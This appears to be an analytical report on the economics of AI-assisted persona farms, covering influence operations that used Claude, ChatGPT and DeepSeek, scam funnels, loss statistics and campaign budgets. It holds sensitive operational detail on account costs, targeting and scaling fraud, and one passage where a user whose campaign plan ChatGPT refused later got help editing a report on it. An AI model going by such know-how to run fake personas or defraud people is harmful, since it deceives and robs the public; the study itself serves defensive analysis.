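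In 2025 Anthropic banned an operator who had given much of that job to Claude. The operator ran about 100 political personas on Facebook and X, apparently as a commercial service with at least four separate campaigns. Claude wrote the comments in each persona's voice and language and decided when an account would comment, like or share, according to The Hacker News' *Claude AI Exploited to Operate 100+ Fake Political Personas* (2025). A structured file for each persona recorded its traits and past activity.

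The persona files may save more than the automated writing does. When a worker leaves a farm, the replacement has to learn a dozen invented characters or risk contradicting their earlier posts, whereas software can read the file each time it writes. The number of accounts per operator depends partly on how many characters one person can keep straight, so software could raise it well above the ten or so that a worker can write for by hand at 20 posts a day per account. We can't tell from this case how far it would rise, because nobody has published the size of the operator's staff.

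Anthropic's September 2026 report describes nine more influence operations, most of which used Claude in an office that already had staff. Employees and contractors of Russian state media used it to turn newswire copy into finished articles and broadcast captions. A pro-Russian radio operation in the Central African Republic used it to write scripts and employment contracts, and to score articles to help decide which staff to fire. An Iranian propaganda office in Mashhad used it for planning, while dozens of activists repackaged material for different audiences.

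Other operators had hardly any staff. A French advertising agency called LKM Company ran about 70 fake local news sites, along with 70 matching X accounts and more than 250 commenting accounts. Claude rewrote real news for different political audiences, and the sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. At one article an hour, that is more than 1,100 eight-hour days, or a year's work for four to five people, who would have needed to know all those languages between them. A business like this probably saves more on translators than on writers.

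One person in Bangladesh used a script that had Claude write 15 headlines, three invented news stories and 15 descriptions for an image generator each time it ran. The script produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, which would take only 100 runs. A Kenyan operator chose the topics and talking points for political posts, then asked for the posts 50 at a time, and used the same method to advertise shops.

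These cases are a biased sample because they include only people who chose Claude and whom Anthropic caught. An operator who wants a fully automatic farm has good reason to use an open model instead, which anyone can download and alter, because no company can cut off access to it.

### Have fully automated farms arrived?

In September 2026 The New York Times reported that groups in Iran, China and Israel had used such models to run fake accounts. According to American officials cited in The Jerusalem Post's summary, this was one of the first times that agents (programs that carry out tasks without constant prompting) built on Chinese models had handled every stage of an influence campaign, from opening accounts to coordinating messages. *Especially Disturbing and Dangerous* (Adelson, 2026), a Hebrew article on the Israeli site ynet, went further and described armies of bots that no longer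 need a human operator in the background, though the same passage says they work "almost" without human contact.

The one operation with published details is less impressive. IntelEye, a company in Tel Aviv, used the Chinese model DeepSeek to comment on posts about Israel's coming election. Its co-founder, Maor Sellek, told the Times that the company had bought 10,000 accounts and handed them to agents, but that only about 1,000 worked and the agents had little success. Sellek called the project defensive research, which gave him a reason to play down its effect. Whatever the motive, the purchase means that people obtained the accounts before software took over.

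Iran's campaign may have been small. Its accounts posed as ordinary Americans and had nearly 80,000 followers in the first half of 2026, according to *AI agents created thousands of fake accounts* (2026), a summary on ChinaTechNews. Meta removed a 35-account Iranian network with 79,400 followers in the same period, which suggests but doesn't prove that the two are the same. If they are, the accounts on Meta's platforms would have needed only about four writers at 20 posts a day each. Automating the work would save a few hundred dollars a month per writer at Cyber Front Z's wages. Officials said little about the Chinese campaign except that it was an experiment with the same approach.

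| Operation | What software did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Influence service, 2025 | Wrote comments and chose when about 100 personas would act | Apparently sold the service to clients |
| Bangladeshi news operation | Wrote stories in batches and queued videos | One person wrote the scripts and rotated 29 Claude accounts |
| Iranian exile network | Wrote posts and chatted as a real activist | A committee, editors and managers approved content |
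| Chinese dating apps | Chatted as more than 4,700 personas | Built the apps, made video calls and followed users |
| IntelEye | Ran about 1,000 accounts and left comments | Bought 10,000 accounts |

The exile network, which Anthropic linked to the Iranian opposition group MEK, used a shared agent that kept long-term instructions and could produce content without a person directing each session. The network also had a committee, contracts and a chain of reviewers behind the agent, so someone who saw only the agent's logs might wrongly conclude that it ran itself.

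Software can now post, reply and choose when to do so for long periods without anyone approving each step. The Bangladeshi operation comes closest to running a whole farm this way, and Anthropic calls it semi-autonomous. There is no good evidence in any of these cases that software obtained the accounts, ran them and then collected the money or satisfied the client with nobody involved. The officials' report that agents opened their own accounts may be an exception for obtaining and running them, but the supporting evidence has not been published, and the only operator to describe its methods bought its accounts.

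Agents have not visibly flooded the platforms either. *More Sophistication, Less Slop*, a study by the technology contractor Two Six Technologies of Russian and Chinese inauthentic accounts on X, found that the accounts' post volumes fell by half during 2024–2026. The number of active accounts stayed between 5,000 and 11,000 for each country, and the company concluded that the operators were probably using AI to improve their posts rather than to produce more. The study counts only accounts that its analysts recognised, and better writing makes fakes harder to recognise, so the true fall may be smaller. Even so, if the price of text had been holding these operators back, they should have posted much more as that price fell.

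### What stays costly when text is nearly free

Some farms got text almost for free before they had AI, by copying it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes a pro-Russian campaign to promote a fake research body, the International Burke Institute. Of 36 articles checked on the institute's website, 34 were copied from elsewhere on the internet, some under the wrong authors' names. The campaign used AI to write social media posts promoting the site. For a farm like this, AI's advantage over copying is that it can vary the wording, which makes it harder for investigators to link accounts. A calculation of cost per post doesn't include that benefit.

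Musser warned that maintaining accounts and finding ways to distribute content may cost some operations more than writing it. This would be true of the example farm after it replaced 31 of its 40 writers. It would still employ 20 people to open accounts, look after phones and supervise, for a total of $6,800 to $8,800 a month, while the nine remaining writers would cost less than half as much. The cost of writing would fall by about 54 to 73 per cent, depending on wages and the model's price, but total spending would fall by only about 32 to 45 per cent.

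Working accounts still cost far more than text. IntelEye got one usable account for every ten it bought. At the average bulk price for Facebook accounts in 2025, 10,000 would have cost €860, or 86 cents per usable account. Even in 2023, 86 cents would have bought several hundred unchecked posts from GPT-4. A new account also has no followers, however good its posts are. The Russian state-media staff avoided this problem because their employers already had channels with an audience.

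Live video still needed people in the dating-app case, but technology is reducing that cost too. Most of the insiders Gressel and colleagues asked about AI said face-swapping was routine for short "verification" calls. A compound can therefore keep a few performers for the difficult calls and let ordinary chatters handle the rest.

Taking the money is the hardest work to automate. Insiders told the researchers that senior specialists handle this stage because it requires improvisation and a single mistake can waste weeks of chat. In the Myanmar division, these specialists belonged to a group of about 40 people that also included managers, money launderers and technicians. If software doubled the number of victims who were ready to pay, the specialists would have to work faster, train others or let some victims go. The owner's gain from automating the chat therefore depends on how many more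 victims the specialists can handle and how much each one pays.

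## Estimating what fraud brings in

Automating the chat pays off only if victims send enough extra money to cover its cost. An analyst can estimate a fraud farm's income by multiplying six numbers: the number of people contacted, the share who reply, the share of repliers who come to trust the persona, the share of those who pay, the average payment, and the share of the money the farm keeps after laundering.

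Suppose 100,000 people see an advertisement and 1 per cent (1,000) reply. If a fifth of those who reply (200) trust the persona, and a quarter of those (50) pay an average of $1,000, the farm takes $50,000. If launderers keep a fifth, the farm has $40,000 left for wages, accounts and advertising.

Errors also multiply along the funnel. If each of the six figures could be half or double the analyst's best guess, the highest possible estimate is 4,096 times the lowest. Analysts are therefore safer starting with the figure closest to the revenue, such as a total from payment records, and working backwards.

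### Date Bait, stage by stage

Date Bait, the network that used a fake dating service to defraud Indonesian men, left evidence of most stages but few numbers.

| Stage | Evidence | Whose figure |
|---|---|---|
| People contacted | Paid social media advertisements | No figure |
| Replies | Chats with the AI receptionist | No figure |
| Targets being worked | Hundreds at a time | The scammers' own, unverified |
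| Victims who paid | Likely hundreds a month | OpenAI's, based mainly on the scammers' messages |
| Amount paid | One demand for about $1,200, and a "kill" value for each victim | The scammers' own demands and forecasts |
| Total takings | Thousands of dollars a day | The scammers' own, unverified |
| Share kept | None | No figure |

If the network took $3,000 a day from 300 victims a month, each paid $300 on average. At that average, no more than a quarter of them could have paid the $1,200 that the scammers demanded late in the scheme to correct an invented data error. Earlier payments were for things like a "VIP card" or a hotel deposit, and many victims probably stopped after a few of these. Multiplying 300 victims by $1,200 would give $360,000 a month, four times the $90,000 that the daily takings imply.

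Dividing the number of payers by the number of targets gives a rough conversion rate. If staff were working 300 targets at once and each stayed for ten days, about 900 would pass through in a month, and 300 payers would be a third of them. If each stayed only three days, 3,000 would pass through and a tenth would have paid. Investigators with the network's status reports, which listed each victim's progress and the staff assigned to them, could measure the length of stay.

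The kill values need more care because they were estimates of what a final demand might extract. Adding them up would give expected revenue rather than actual revenue. The network's tracking links and promotional codes, combined with the advertising platform's record of views and clicks, could provide data on the earliest stages of the fraud.

Fees for laundering are harder to find. Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) reports that Chinese-language networks laundered $16.1 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, but the fee can't be worked out from the volume. Date Bait's victims paid by bank transfer or digital wallet, and those payments may cost more or less to launder than cryptocurrency. At a fee of 10 per cent, the network would keep $81,000 of its $90,000 a month, and at 40 per cent it would keep $54,000.

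Several personas can also share one victim, as the receptionist and mentor did in Date Bait. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes a probable Cambodian operation that put a target into a WhatsApp group with about half a dozen accounts. One posed as an investment expert and the others as investors of varying confidence. The scammers had translated the whole conversation from Chinese in a single block. An analyst should count such a group as one unit.

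### Charging for the conversation

The Chinese studio whose dating apps used Claude to pose as more than 4,700 people needed fewer steps to turn users into paying customers, because it sold the conversation itself. Its American users got a quota of messages and matches, then had to buy coins for more.

Anthropic found that the studio's software also generated fake likes and visitors, and moved each conversation through a fixed sequence of stages. It tracked which users had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot. The studio could therefore measure trust, the part of the funnel that outsiders can rarely see.

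Anthropic gives no revenue figure, but the number of messages suggests the studio needed little from each user to cover the cost of messaging. If each message cost 1 cent, including the model and the gig workers, the 2.36 million messages sent in two weeks would have cost $23,600, or 94 cents for each of the 25,000 users. If only 5 per cent of users bought coins, each buyer would have had to spend an average of about $19 to cover that cost.

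Someone who lost $19 this way is unlikely to file a complaint, so police figures would miss most of the income. App-store sales data might also miss some of it, because the apps could send payments to outside processors through a built-in browser. The studio could hide this feature while Apple or Google reviewed the app.

### Earning a salary under a false name

North Korean IT workers use false identities to get remote jobs at foreign companies. Their funnel runs from applications to interviews, job offers and months of employment, and they collect the money as wages. An employer that thinks it has hired an American mails a laptop to a US address, where an accomplice keeps it running in a "laptop farm" so the worker can log in from abroad.

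Christina Chapman ran such a farm from her home in Arizona, where investigators seized more than 90 laptops. The Justice Department's case against her gives unusually complete figures. Between 2020 and 2023, the scheme used 68 stolen American identities, deceived 309 American companies and brought in more than $17 million, or about $55,000 per company and $250,000 per identity. There were more than four companies for every identity, so some identities must have been used for several jobs, at once or one after another.

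These identities were stolen, so they are only partly synthetic, but the workers still had to pose as their owners in interviews and at work. The Block's *AI adoption in crypto crime rose 40% over the past year* (2026) reports that North Korean workers have used deepfakes (AI-made imitations of a face or voice) to get into companies.

Loss statistics are a poor guide to this income. An employer that received usable work may not count the salary as a loss, and may never discover who did the job. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which summarises reports to its Internet Crime Complaint Center, records only $12.6 million in losses from employment complaints that mention AI. It also says that fake applicants generally seem to want access to company networks. A better estimate would use payroll records to multiply the number of jobs by the average salary and the time each worker lasted,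 then subtract what the accomplices charged.

### Why scammers turn people away

A scammer with a limited staff doesn't want a reply from everyone. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, explained this with a model in which every target the scammer pursues costs *C*. A target who would pay brings a net gain of *G*, and everyone else brings nothing. If the share of people who would pay is *d*, pursuing everyone is profitable only when:

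*d* > *C*/(*G* + *C*)

If one person in a hundred would pay, the gain from each success has to be more than 99 times the cost of an attempt for the fraud to make a profit.

When pursuing everyone would lose money, the scammer has to choose targets. Herley assumes the scammer can rank people, though imperfectly, by how promising they look. The scammer starts at the top of the ranking and stops when the next group would cost more to pursue than it would bring in.

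In one of Herley's examples, a scammer who compares a person who would pay with one who wouldn't can pick the right one 90 per cent of the time. A success gains him nine times what an attempt costs. If 10 per cent of the population would pay, he does best to pursue 82 per cent of them and 18 per cent of everyone else. If only 1 per cent would pay, he should pursue just 34 per cent of them and 1.3 per cent of everyone else, because pursuing less promising targets would bring in too many people who waste his time. A tenfold drop in the number of people who would pay therefore cuts the number of actual victims by a factor of 24.

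Herley argues that absurd emails about West African fortunes help scammers by putting off people who would become suspicious later. Sending the emails costs almost nothing, but every reply starts a long correspondence. A more believable email would attract more people who would eventually pay, but also many more who would grow suspicious after taking up days of the scammer's work. Of the scam emails collected on one website, 51 per cent mentioned Nigeria and another 34 per cent mentioned other West African countries.

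Herley didn't interview scammers, so his evidence for their motive is indirect. They may simply have copied letters that had worked before. His model could still explain why those letters survived, because scammers who used less profitable ones would be more likely to give up.

Date Bait screened people in other ways. Its advertisements targeted men interested in golf and yachts, who were likely to have money, and the first small payment showed which of them were willing to pay. The AI receptionist dealt with targets before a human mentor spent any time on them. The kill value then gave managers a rough version of Herley's ranking.

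### What happens when conversation gets cheaper

Suppose a chatter costs $2 an hour and spends ten hours on each target, and a victim pays $2,000. Each target costs $20, so pursuing one is profitable on average if the chance of payment is above 1 per cent. If software reduces the work to one hour, the cost falls to $2 and the threshold to 0.1 per cent.

The table applies this to three groups of people who have replied, and it leaves out the cost of the software. Each group contains five people who would pay, so each group would bring in $10,000.

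| Group | People | Profit at $20 each | Profit at $2 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promising | 100 | $8,000 | $9,800 |
| Doubtful | 1,000 | −$10,000 | $8,000 |
| Unpromising | 10,000 | −$190,000 | −$10,000 |

When a conversation costs $20, the farm talks only to the promising group and makes a profit of $8,000. When the cost falls to $2, it also talks to the doubtful group, and its profit rises to $17,800. It now holds 11 times as many conversations but has only twice as many victims, so its average takings per conversation fall from $100 to about $18. An analyst who multiplied the new number of conversations by the old average would estimate takings of $110,000, when the true figure is $20,000.

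Poorer people also become worth pursuing when each attempt costs less. With a 1 per cent chance of success, a fraudster who spent $20 on each target needed $2,000 from each victim to break even, but at $2 per target, $200 is enough.

Cheap conversation also helps small gangs survive bad luck. In another of Herley's examples, a scammer has $10,000, spends $20 on each attempt and succeeds once in a thousand tries on average. He has about a 60 per cent chance of running out of money before he finds his first victim. At $2 an attempt, that chance falls below 1 per cent.

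It also weakens a defence Herley suggested, wasting scammers' time with plausible targets who never pay. In the example above, 100 dead-end conversations at $20 each would use up everything one victim paid. At $2 each, it would take 1,000.

In testimony to Congress, Ari Redbord of TRM Labs made the stronger prediction that the volume of attacks would "increase exponentially" as the cost of launching one approached zero. The example suggests that messages could multiply far faster than losses. If conversation were free, the farm would talk to all 11,100 people, 111 times as many as at first, but find only 15 victims instead of five. Real farms would probably gain less, because they compete for the same victims and still need skilled people to take the money.

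The model also predicts that scammers' first messages should become more believable if follow-up is cheap, because scammers then have less reason to scare off sceptics. Investigators could check this. OpenAI has found scammers using ChatGPT to write opening messages that may be more engaging and sound less foreign. This fits the prediction, but they may be doing it only because better writing is now easy to get.

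### What the loss totals count

The FBI received just over a million complaints of internet crime in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion. That total is far too broad for estimating what persona farms earn, because much of the crime doesn't involve personas. The romance category, at $929 million, is too narrow. The FBI gives each complaint only one crime type, so a scam that begins with a romance and ends with a fake investment may be counted as investment fraud instead. Cryptocurrency investment fraud, which the FBI attributes largely to Southeast Asian gangs using forced labour, accounted for $7.2 billion and is the better starting point for estimating what scam compounds earn.

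Thomson Reuters cites research suggesting that 85 per cent of fraud victims tell nobody. If so, the actual number of victims would be about 6.7 times the number reported. The Consumer Federation of America made a similar adjustment and estimated that Americans lost $148 billion in 2025, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026).

Multiplying the money in this way assumes that victims who did not report their losses lost as much on average as those who did. People are probably more likely to report a lost pension than a lost $50. If the 85 per cent who did not report lost a tenth as much on average, the FBI's $20.9 billion would become about $33 billion, rather than $139 billion.

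Double counting inflates totals. The FBI removes duplicate losses as far as it can, but it warns that its figure for recovery scams, which offer to get a victim's money back for a fee, may include money lost in an earlier fraud. The 10,516 recovery scam complaints totaled $1.4 billion in losses, or about $133,000 each. The average cryptocurrency investment complaint was about $117,000, and few people would pay more to recover their money than they had lost. Much of the $1.4 billion must therefore be the original losses.

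beSpacific's summary contains another trap, stating that AI-enabled fraud "added another" $6.3 billion to the Consumer Federation's estimate. In the FBI's data, "AI related" is a label that analysts attach to complaints already counted under a crime type. The $6.3 billion shouldn't be added to a total scaled up from the same complaints.

Blockchain analysts count payments to cryptocurrency wallets they have linked to scams, rather than relying on victims' reports. Chainalysis found at least $14 billion in scam payments worldwide for 2025 and expects the figure to reach as much as $17 billion as it identifies more wallets, according to AMBCrypto's *Crypto scam losses could reach $17B as approval phishing operations scale*. TRM Labs' *TRM's New Crypto Crime Report Shows Illicit Flows Hit a Record* puts the amount sent to fraud schemes that year at about $35 billion. A gap this large suggests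 that the companies disagree about which wallets belong to scammers or which schemes count as fraud. Neither figure includes ordinary bank transfers like those Date Bait's victims made.

Revisions make growth hard to measure. Chainalysis first estimated $9.9 billion for 2024 and then raised it to $12 billion, according to ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site. Comparing the $14 billion for 2025 with the revised figure gives growth of 17 per cent, while comparing the $17 billion projection with the original figure gives 72 per cent. Fortune (2026) reported about 30 per cent. A sound comparison uses estimates made at the same stage. The first published counts, $9.9 billion for 2024 and $14 billion for 2025, give growth of 41 per cent.

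Sources also mix up totals. Thomson Reuters treated $16.6 billion, the FBI's 2024 total for reported losses from all internet crime, as losses from cryptocurrency scams alone, and tried to explain why it was so much higher than the blockchain estimates for that year. The FBI's cryptocurrency figure was about $9.3 billion, slightly below Chainalysis's first estimate.

### Do scams that use AI earn more?

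The most widely repeated claim comes from Chainalysis, which found that scams linked to AI vendors took an average of $3.2 million per operation, compared with $719,000 for those without such links. Infosecurity Magazine's *Impersonation Fraud Drives Record $17bn in Crypto Losses* reports this as 4.5 times as much revenue.

Chainalysis identified AI-linked scams using data on known scammers who had bought AI tools with cryptocurrency, according to Investment Executive, a Canadian financial publication. A gang that pays for ChatGPT by card, or uses a free model, would count as having no AI link. All 34 scam insiders whom Gressel and colleagues asked about AI used ChatGPT every day, so the comparison group probably contains many AI users. If AI raises income, their presence would make the measured difference too small.

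Larger gangs may also be the first to buy AI tools, in which case the difference would exceed AI's effect on income. Suppose AI has no effect on income, and that among 100 gangs, ten large ones take in $5 million each and 90 small ones $500,000 each. If six of the large gangs and four of the small ones buy AI tools, the buyers average $3.2 million and the others $700,000, which is almost exactly the difference Chainalysis found.

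Detection could have a similar effect. When analysts identify more of a gang's wallets, they can count more of its income and are more likely to find a payment to an AI vendor.

Judging by the daily figures, AI-linked scams seem to differ from other scams more in size than in persuasiveness. ForkLog reports that AI-linked scams average $4,838 a day from 35.1 transfers, while the others average $518 from 3.89. That is about $138 per transfer for AI-linked scams and $133 for the others. These dollar amounts are useful only for comparing the two groups, because Chainalysis separately put the average scam payment at $2,764 and must have calculated it differently. But the AI-linked scams received nine times as many transfers of nearly the same size, which is what might happen if a gang had nine times the staff.

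The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* interprets the same numbers as one operation "reaching more people and converting more of them". But Chainalysis compared different operations, and a count of transfers doesn't show how many people either group contacted. AI could well have produced the extra transfers by letting each worker hold more conversations, but a larger staff could also explain them, and these averages can't distinguish the two.

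Complaints to the FBI that mentioned AI reported an average loss of about $39,900, roughly twice the average for the rest. But investment fraud, which causes unusually large losses, made up at least 19 per cent of the AI complaints and only about 7 per cent of the others. Comparing complaints about the same type of fraud removes most of this distortion.

| Crime type | Average loss, AI mentioned | Average loss, AI not mentioned |
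|---|---|---|
| Business email compromise | $224,000 | $122,000 |
| Investment | $145,000 | $117,000 |
| Government impersonation | $27,000 | $25,000 |
| Technical support | $34,000 | $45,000 |
| Romance | $30,000 | $40,000 |

The difference shrinks to 24 per cent within investment fraud, and romance fraud complaints that mentioned AI had smaller losses than those that did not. The large difference for business email compromise, in which criminals trick companies into sending payments, is based on only 135 AI complaints. The FBI's breakdown by type covers only about 13,500 of its 22,364 AI complaints.

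These complaints reflect what victims noticed, and the FBI warns that many victims don't realise AI was involved. Those who spot a deepfake may also stop paying sooner. The FBI's label can also include fraud that didn't use AI, since it requires only that the complaint refer to AI. For example, a victim who bought into a fake AI trading program could be counted even if a person wrote every message.

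Estimates of change over time have the same weakness. TRM Labs found that the share of cryptocurrency scam reports involving AI had risen by as much as 13 times since 2022, according to The Block. By August 2026, reported losses from deepfake scams were already 3.6 times the total for all of 2025. Scammers are almost certainly using more AI than they did in 2022, but victims have also learned to look for it.

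A better test would follow the same gangs before and after their first payment to an AI vendor, and compare them with gangs of similar size and age that didn't buy. If the buyers' income rose faster, analysts could check whether they had also hired more staff. AI seems likely to raise income somewhat, because volunteers in the WhatsApp experiment trusted a chatbot more than a human partner. But the current evidence doesn't justify multiplying a farm's estimated income by 4.5 because it pays for AI.

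## Estimating what influence campaigns cost and achieve

An influence farm's income, unlike a fraud farm's, shows only that a sponsor was willing to pay. An analyst therefore has to estimate separately what a campaign cost and what it achieved.

### Quotes, payments and costs

A campaign's "budget" can mean the price a contractor quotes, the amount the sponsor pays, or the contractor's own costs for staff, accounts and advertising. A quote may never lead to a payment, and a payment may be far larger than the costs if the contractor makes a good profit.

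| Figure | Type | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Most ambitious Rybar proposal | Quote | Up to $600,000 a year |
| The Company, a Russian influence network | Internal budget | Nearly $7.3 million for ten months of 2024 |
| Russian state media employees to a Tennessee company | Alleged payment | Almost $10 million |
| Doppelganger's Facebook advertisements in the EU | Estimated cost | At least $338,000 over about 15 months |
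| Three Doppelganger websites | Recorded cost | $685 in six payments |

The $600,000 Rybar figure comes from sales material that a user linked to the network asked ChatGPT to translate and edit. The services offered included running X and Telegram accounts and placing paid articles in French-language media. One proposal, for an election-interference team that would apparently work in Africa, also included local agents and large public events, so an analyst can't treat the figure as the price of running accounts. OpenAI found no activity on the ground that matched the pitches, and perhaps nobody bought the services.

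Forbidden Stories' *Propaganda Machine* describes leaked papers from the Company, which worked to push the United States and France out of Africa and also operated in Bolivia. The Company's budget of about $730,000 a month covered media as well as political work, which in Senegal included a scenario for a coup.

The Tennessee figure is an allegation. According to German Marshall Fund's *DOJ vs. Doppelganger*, US prosecutors charged two Russian state media employees in September 2024 with funnelling the money to a company that produced online content. The figure shows how much a Russian sponsor might spend on influence, but a media company's fee is weak evidence of the price of fake accounts.

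The US Foreign Agents Registration Act requires people who do political or publicity work for foreign governments to file their agreements and report what they receive and spend. The filings therefore show the quoted price, the payment and the cost separately. Covert farms don't file, but an analyst can judge whether a leaked quote is plausible by comparing it with the declared price of similar open work, such as making videos.

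The best public evidence on Doppelganger's costs comes from records of its purchases. The US Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of Seizure Warrant* (2024), which an FBI agent wrote to seize 32 of the campaign's domains, traces payments for three websites to an account that the agent linked to the contractor ANO Dialog. In February 2023, payments from the account for the sites totaled $53.12, mostly for software to manage them. The domains cost less than $5 each. Another contractor, the Social Design Agency (SDA), had at least 27 invoices for translation, worth thousands of dollars.

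Advertising cost far more. In *Influence by Design*, Bouchaud, Lesplingart and Atanasova (2025) estimate that the campaign paid Meta $338,000 after the EU sanctioned SDA in July 2023. They based this on 480 leaked screenshots of SDA's Facebook advertising accounts and more than 8,000 advertisements that researchers had found. The money bought more than 123,000 clicks, at about $2.75 each. Spending averaged about $22,500 a month from August 2023 to October 2024.

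SDA also planned to post 1,000 comments a day in each of France and Germany, or 60,000 a month in total. Comments cost the Russian operation Cyber Front Z 7 to 11 cents each. At that price, writing SDA's comments by hand would cost $4,200 to $6,600 a month, and about 14 people could do it. The advertisements therefore probably cost at least three times as much as the comments would have, even before any saving from AI.

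### How many people the campaigns reached

SDA's plans included ambitious audience forecasts. In one plan for Ukraine, SDA promised 50,000 comments a month, with 10 million views and a 4 per cent response rate, which works out at 200 views and eight responses per comment. The plan also included a news website with 30,000 daily readers and 25 million views within six months. Even if the site had drawn all 30,000 readers from the first day, each would have had to open between four and five pages a day.

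For the United States, SDA proposed 200 X accounts, four for each state, with half dormant. They were supposed to have a million followers within a year, or about 10,000 for each active account. By comparison, the 21 accounts and pages that Meta linked to SDA in the first half of 2026 had about 1,300 followers in total.

The six Rybar tweets from a single prompt, part of an operation that OpenAI called "Fish Food", show how closely views follow an account's follower count. The most viewed tweet got 150,000 views, over 2,600 times as many as the least viewed, which got 57. Its account had more than 700 times as many followers, so it got about one view for every four followers, compared with one for every 15 for the least viewed tweet. Sharing, luck or X's ranking of posts could explain the difference in views per follower.

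Two Chinese campaigns were much less successful at reaching Americans. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) calls them "Data Center Bandwagon" and "Tech and Tariffs". In the first, fake accounts on X blamed data centres for rising electricity bills and linked to genuine news stories about power auctions. The second used cartoons and short comments to attack American tariffs and technology policy. Related accounts falsely claimed that somebody had stolen their ChatGPT data. Most of the posts OpenAI identified got little or no visible engagement.

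OpenAI has a stake in these findings, since one campaign targeted it and the other criticised the data centres it relies on. This gives it some reason to present opposition to data centres as foreign. But its finding that the campaigns barely spread works against that interest, which makes the finding more credible. Americans were worried about electricity prices before these accounts appeared, so finding the same complaint elsewhere doesn't show that the campaign caused it.

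OpenAI rates operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and measures how far a campaign has spread beyond its own accounts.

| Operation | Evidence of reach | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Data Center Bandwagon, Tech and Tariffs | Little or no engagement on most posts | 1 |
| Fish Food | Between 57 and over 150,000 views for six matching tweets | Top of 3 |
| Trolling Stone, the campaign defending a Russian accused of leading a cult in Argentina | Single-digit engagement on typical Facebook posts, but articles in regional news outlets | Low 4 |
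| No Bell, a Russian operation in Africa | About 3,000 followers for its largest known Facebook page, but articles on news websites | Low 4 |

The scale doesn't measure audience size. Rybar's main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers, yet Fish Food ranks below two operations with tiny followings because those two got articles into real news outlets. Analysts should report the rating alongside view counts.

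### The "cyber special operations" files

The fullest account of a state-run operation comes from a ChatGPT user whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement. The user asked the model to edit status reports on "cyber special operations", meaning covert campaigns against critics and foreign politicians. According to one report, a single province had 300 operators, and other reports mentioned similar teams elsewhere. The teams used thousands of accounts on Chinese networks and more than 300 foreign platforms. They claimed to have made millions of posts on the Chinese networks and tens of thousands on the foreign ones.

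The user's own unit had made over 50,000 posts on Western platforms, and under 0.3 per cent of them drew much response. If the unit included all 300 operators, each would have averaged about 167 posts, less than the quota for a single shift at Cyber Front Z. The unit probably had fewer operators, or its staff spent most of their time on Chinese networks and on work other than posting.

Three hundred people would cost more than $100,000 a month even at Cyber Front Z's low wages. But a police force may already employ them, in which case a campaign takes them away from other work instead of adding to the payroll. Dividing their salaries by the number of foreign posts would overstate the cost per post, because the salaries also cover domestic work.

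One of the campaigns targeted Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who has since become prime minister. In mid-October 2025, after she criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against her that included fake complaints from foreign residents and posts about the cost of living. ChatGPT refused, but by the end of the month the user was editing a report on what was clearly the same campaign. This was the campaign that lost almost 200 accounts within days.

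OpenAI searched for a hashtag named in the report and found a small number of posts using it on X, the art site Pixiv and the blogging service Blogspot. The most viewed picture on Pixiv had 108 views, and no video on one related YouTube channel had more than four views. These are minimum figures, because more successful posts may have disappeared with the deleted accounts. Even so, accounts that last only a few days have little time to gain followers.

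Losing the accounts would have cost the operators little money. Verification codes for 200 replacements would cost $20 at 10 cents each, and setting up the accounts would take about 33 hours at ten minutes each. SDA also planned for account losses, calling for "perishable" accounts on Facebook, X and YouTube, mainly to post comments.

Other Chinese campaigns aimed at a much smaller audience, sometimes just one person. The user claimed that operators had provoked a critic called Hui Bo into arguments on X and then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. They had also created dozens of accounts that looked like his. In November 2025 OpenAI found that X had restricted his account and that the impostors were appearing in searches, although it couldn't confirm that the complaints had caused the restriction. In another case, operators spread a fake obituary and pictures of a gravestone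 for Jie Lijian, a living dissident.

The user claimed that this kind of harassment had silenced some dissidents, but Hui Bo and another prominent target, known as Teacher Li, were still active at the end of November. To measure the effect, an analyst would have to compare how often targets posted before and after the harassment, preferably alongside similar critics who were not harassed, and interview those who stopped.

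### Why sponsors keep paying

Contractors have good reason to prefer targets they can control, such as a number of posts. In *Projects 2026*, Khodorkovsky published a translation of a leaked SDA planning file that sets monthly targets for eight projects. None of the targets is for the number of readers or viewers. A fake think tank had to produce 230 texts, 500 images and 300 social media posts. A French video project had to produce 540 videos by adapting 90 clips for six platforms.

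China also uses contractors. The German Marshall Fund's *Outsourcing Influence* (2026) describes a market in which private firms sell censorship, surveillance and propaganda to the state. The people behind Data Center Bandwagon probably worked for such a firm, with provincial governments as clients. They used ChatGPT to polish their work reports, so a client who judges the work by those reports may be paying partly for good report-writing.

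Some sponsors ask for results, but these are hard to verify. SDA's plan for Israel used the number of Israelis who supported Russia as its main measure of success. That number could rise or fall because of the war in Ukraine or a diplomatic dispute, regardless of what SDA posted. A sponsor could learn more by running a campaign in half of a country's regions and comparing them with the rest. SDA's plan to post comments in 20 Ukrainian regions would have suited such a test, but a contractor has little reason to propose a test that might show its work has no effect.

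Closer supervision doesn't solve the problem if the supervisors also want the project to look successful. Shekhovtsov's *The Kremlin's New Contractors* identifies Sofia Zakharova as both a project manager at SDA and an adviser in the Russian Presidential Administration, SDA's client. According to VSquare, files leaked in 2026 include chats from a workplace tool that SDA's staff shared with Kremlin officials, so the officials could see what SDA was doing every day. It is much harder to know whether that work changed anybody's opinion, and an official who had backed the project might not want to find out.

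Exposure can even help a contractor. SDA compiled a list of 15 reports and articles about Doppelganger, by Meta, Microsoft, *Le Monde* and others, and presented it as evidence that Western countries were "seriously concerned by the effectiveness of the project". Bouchaud and colleagues also found that SDA followed press coverage to judge how well the campaign was working. On a Lawfare podcast, Thomas Rid, a historian of disinformation, argued that exposure now helps such operations instead of ending them. That is probably true of their funding, but exposure also led to sanctions and account removals.

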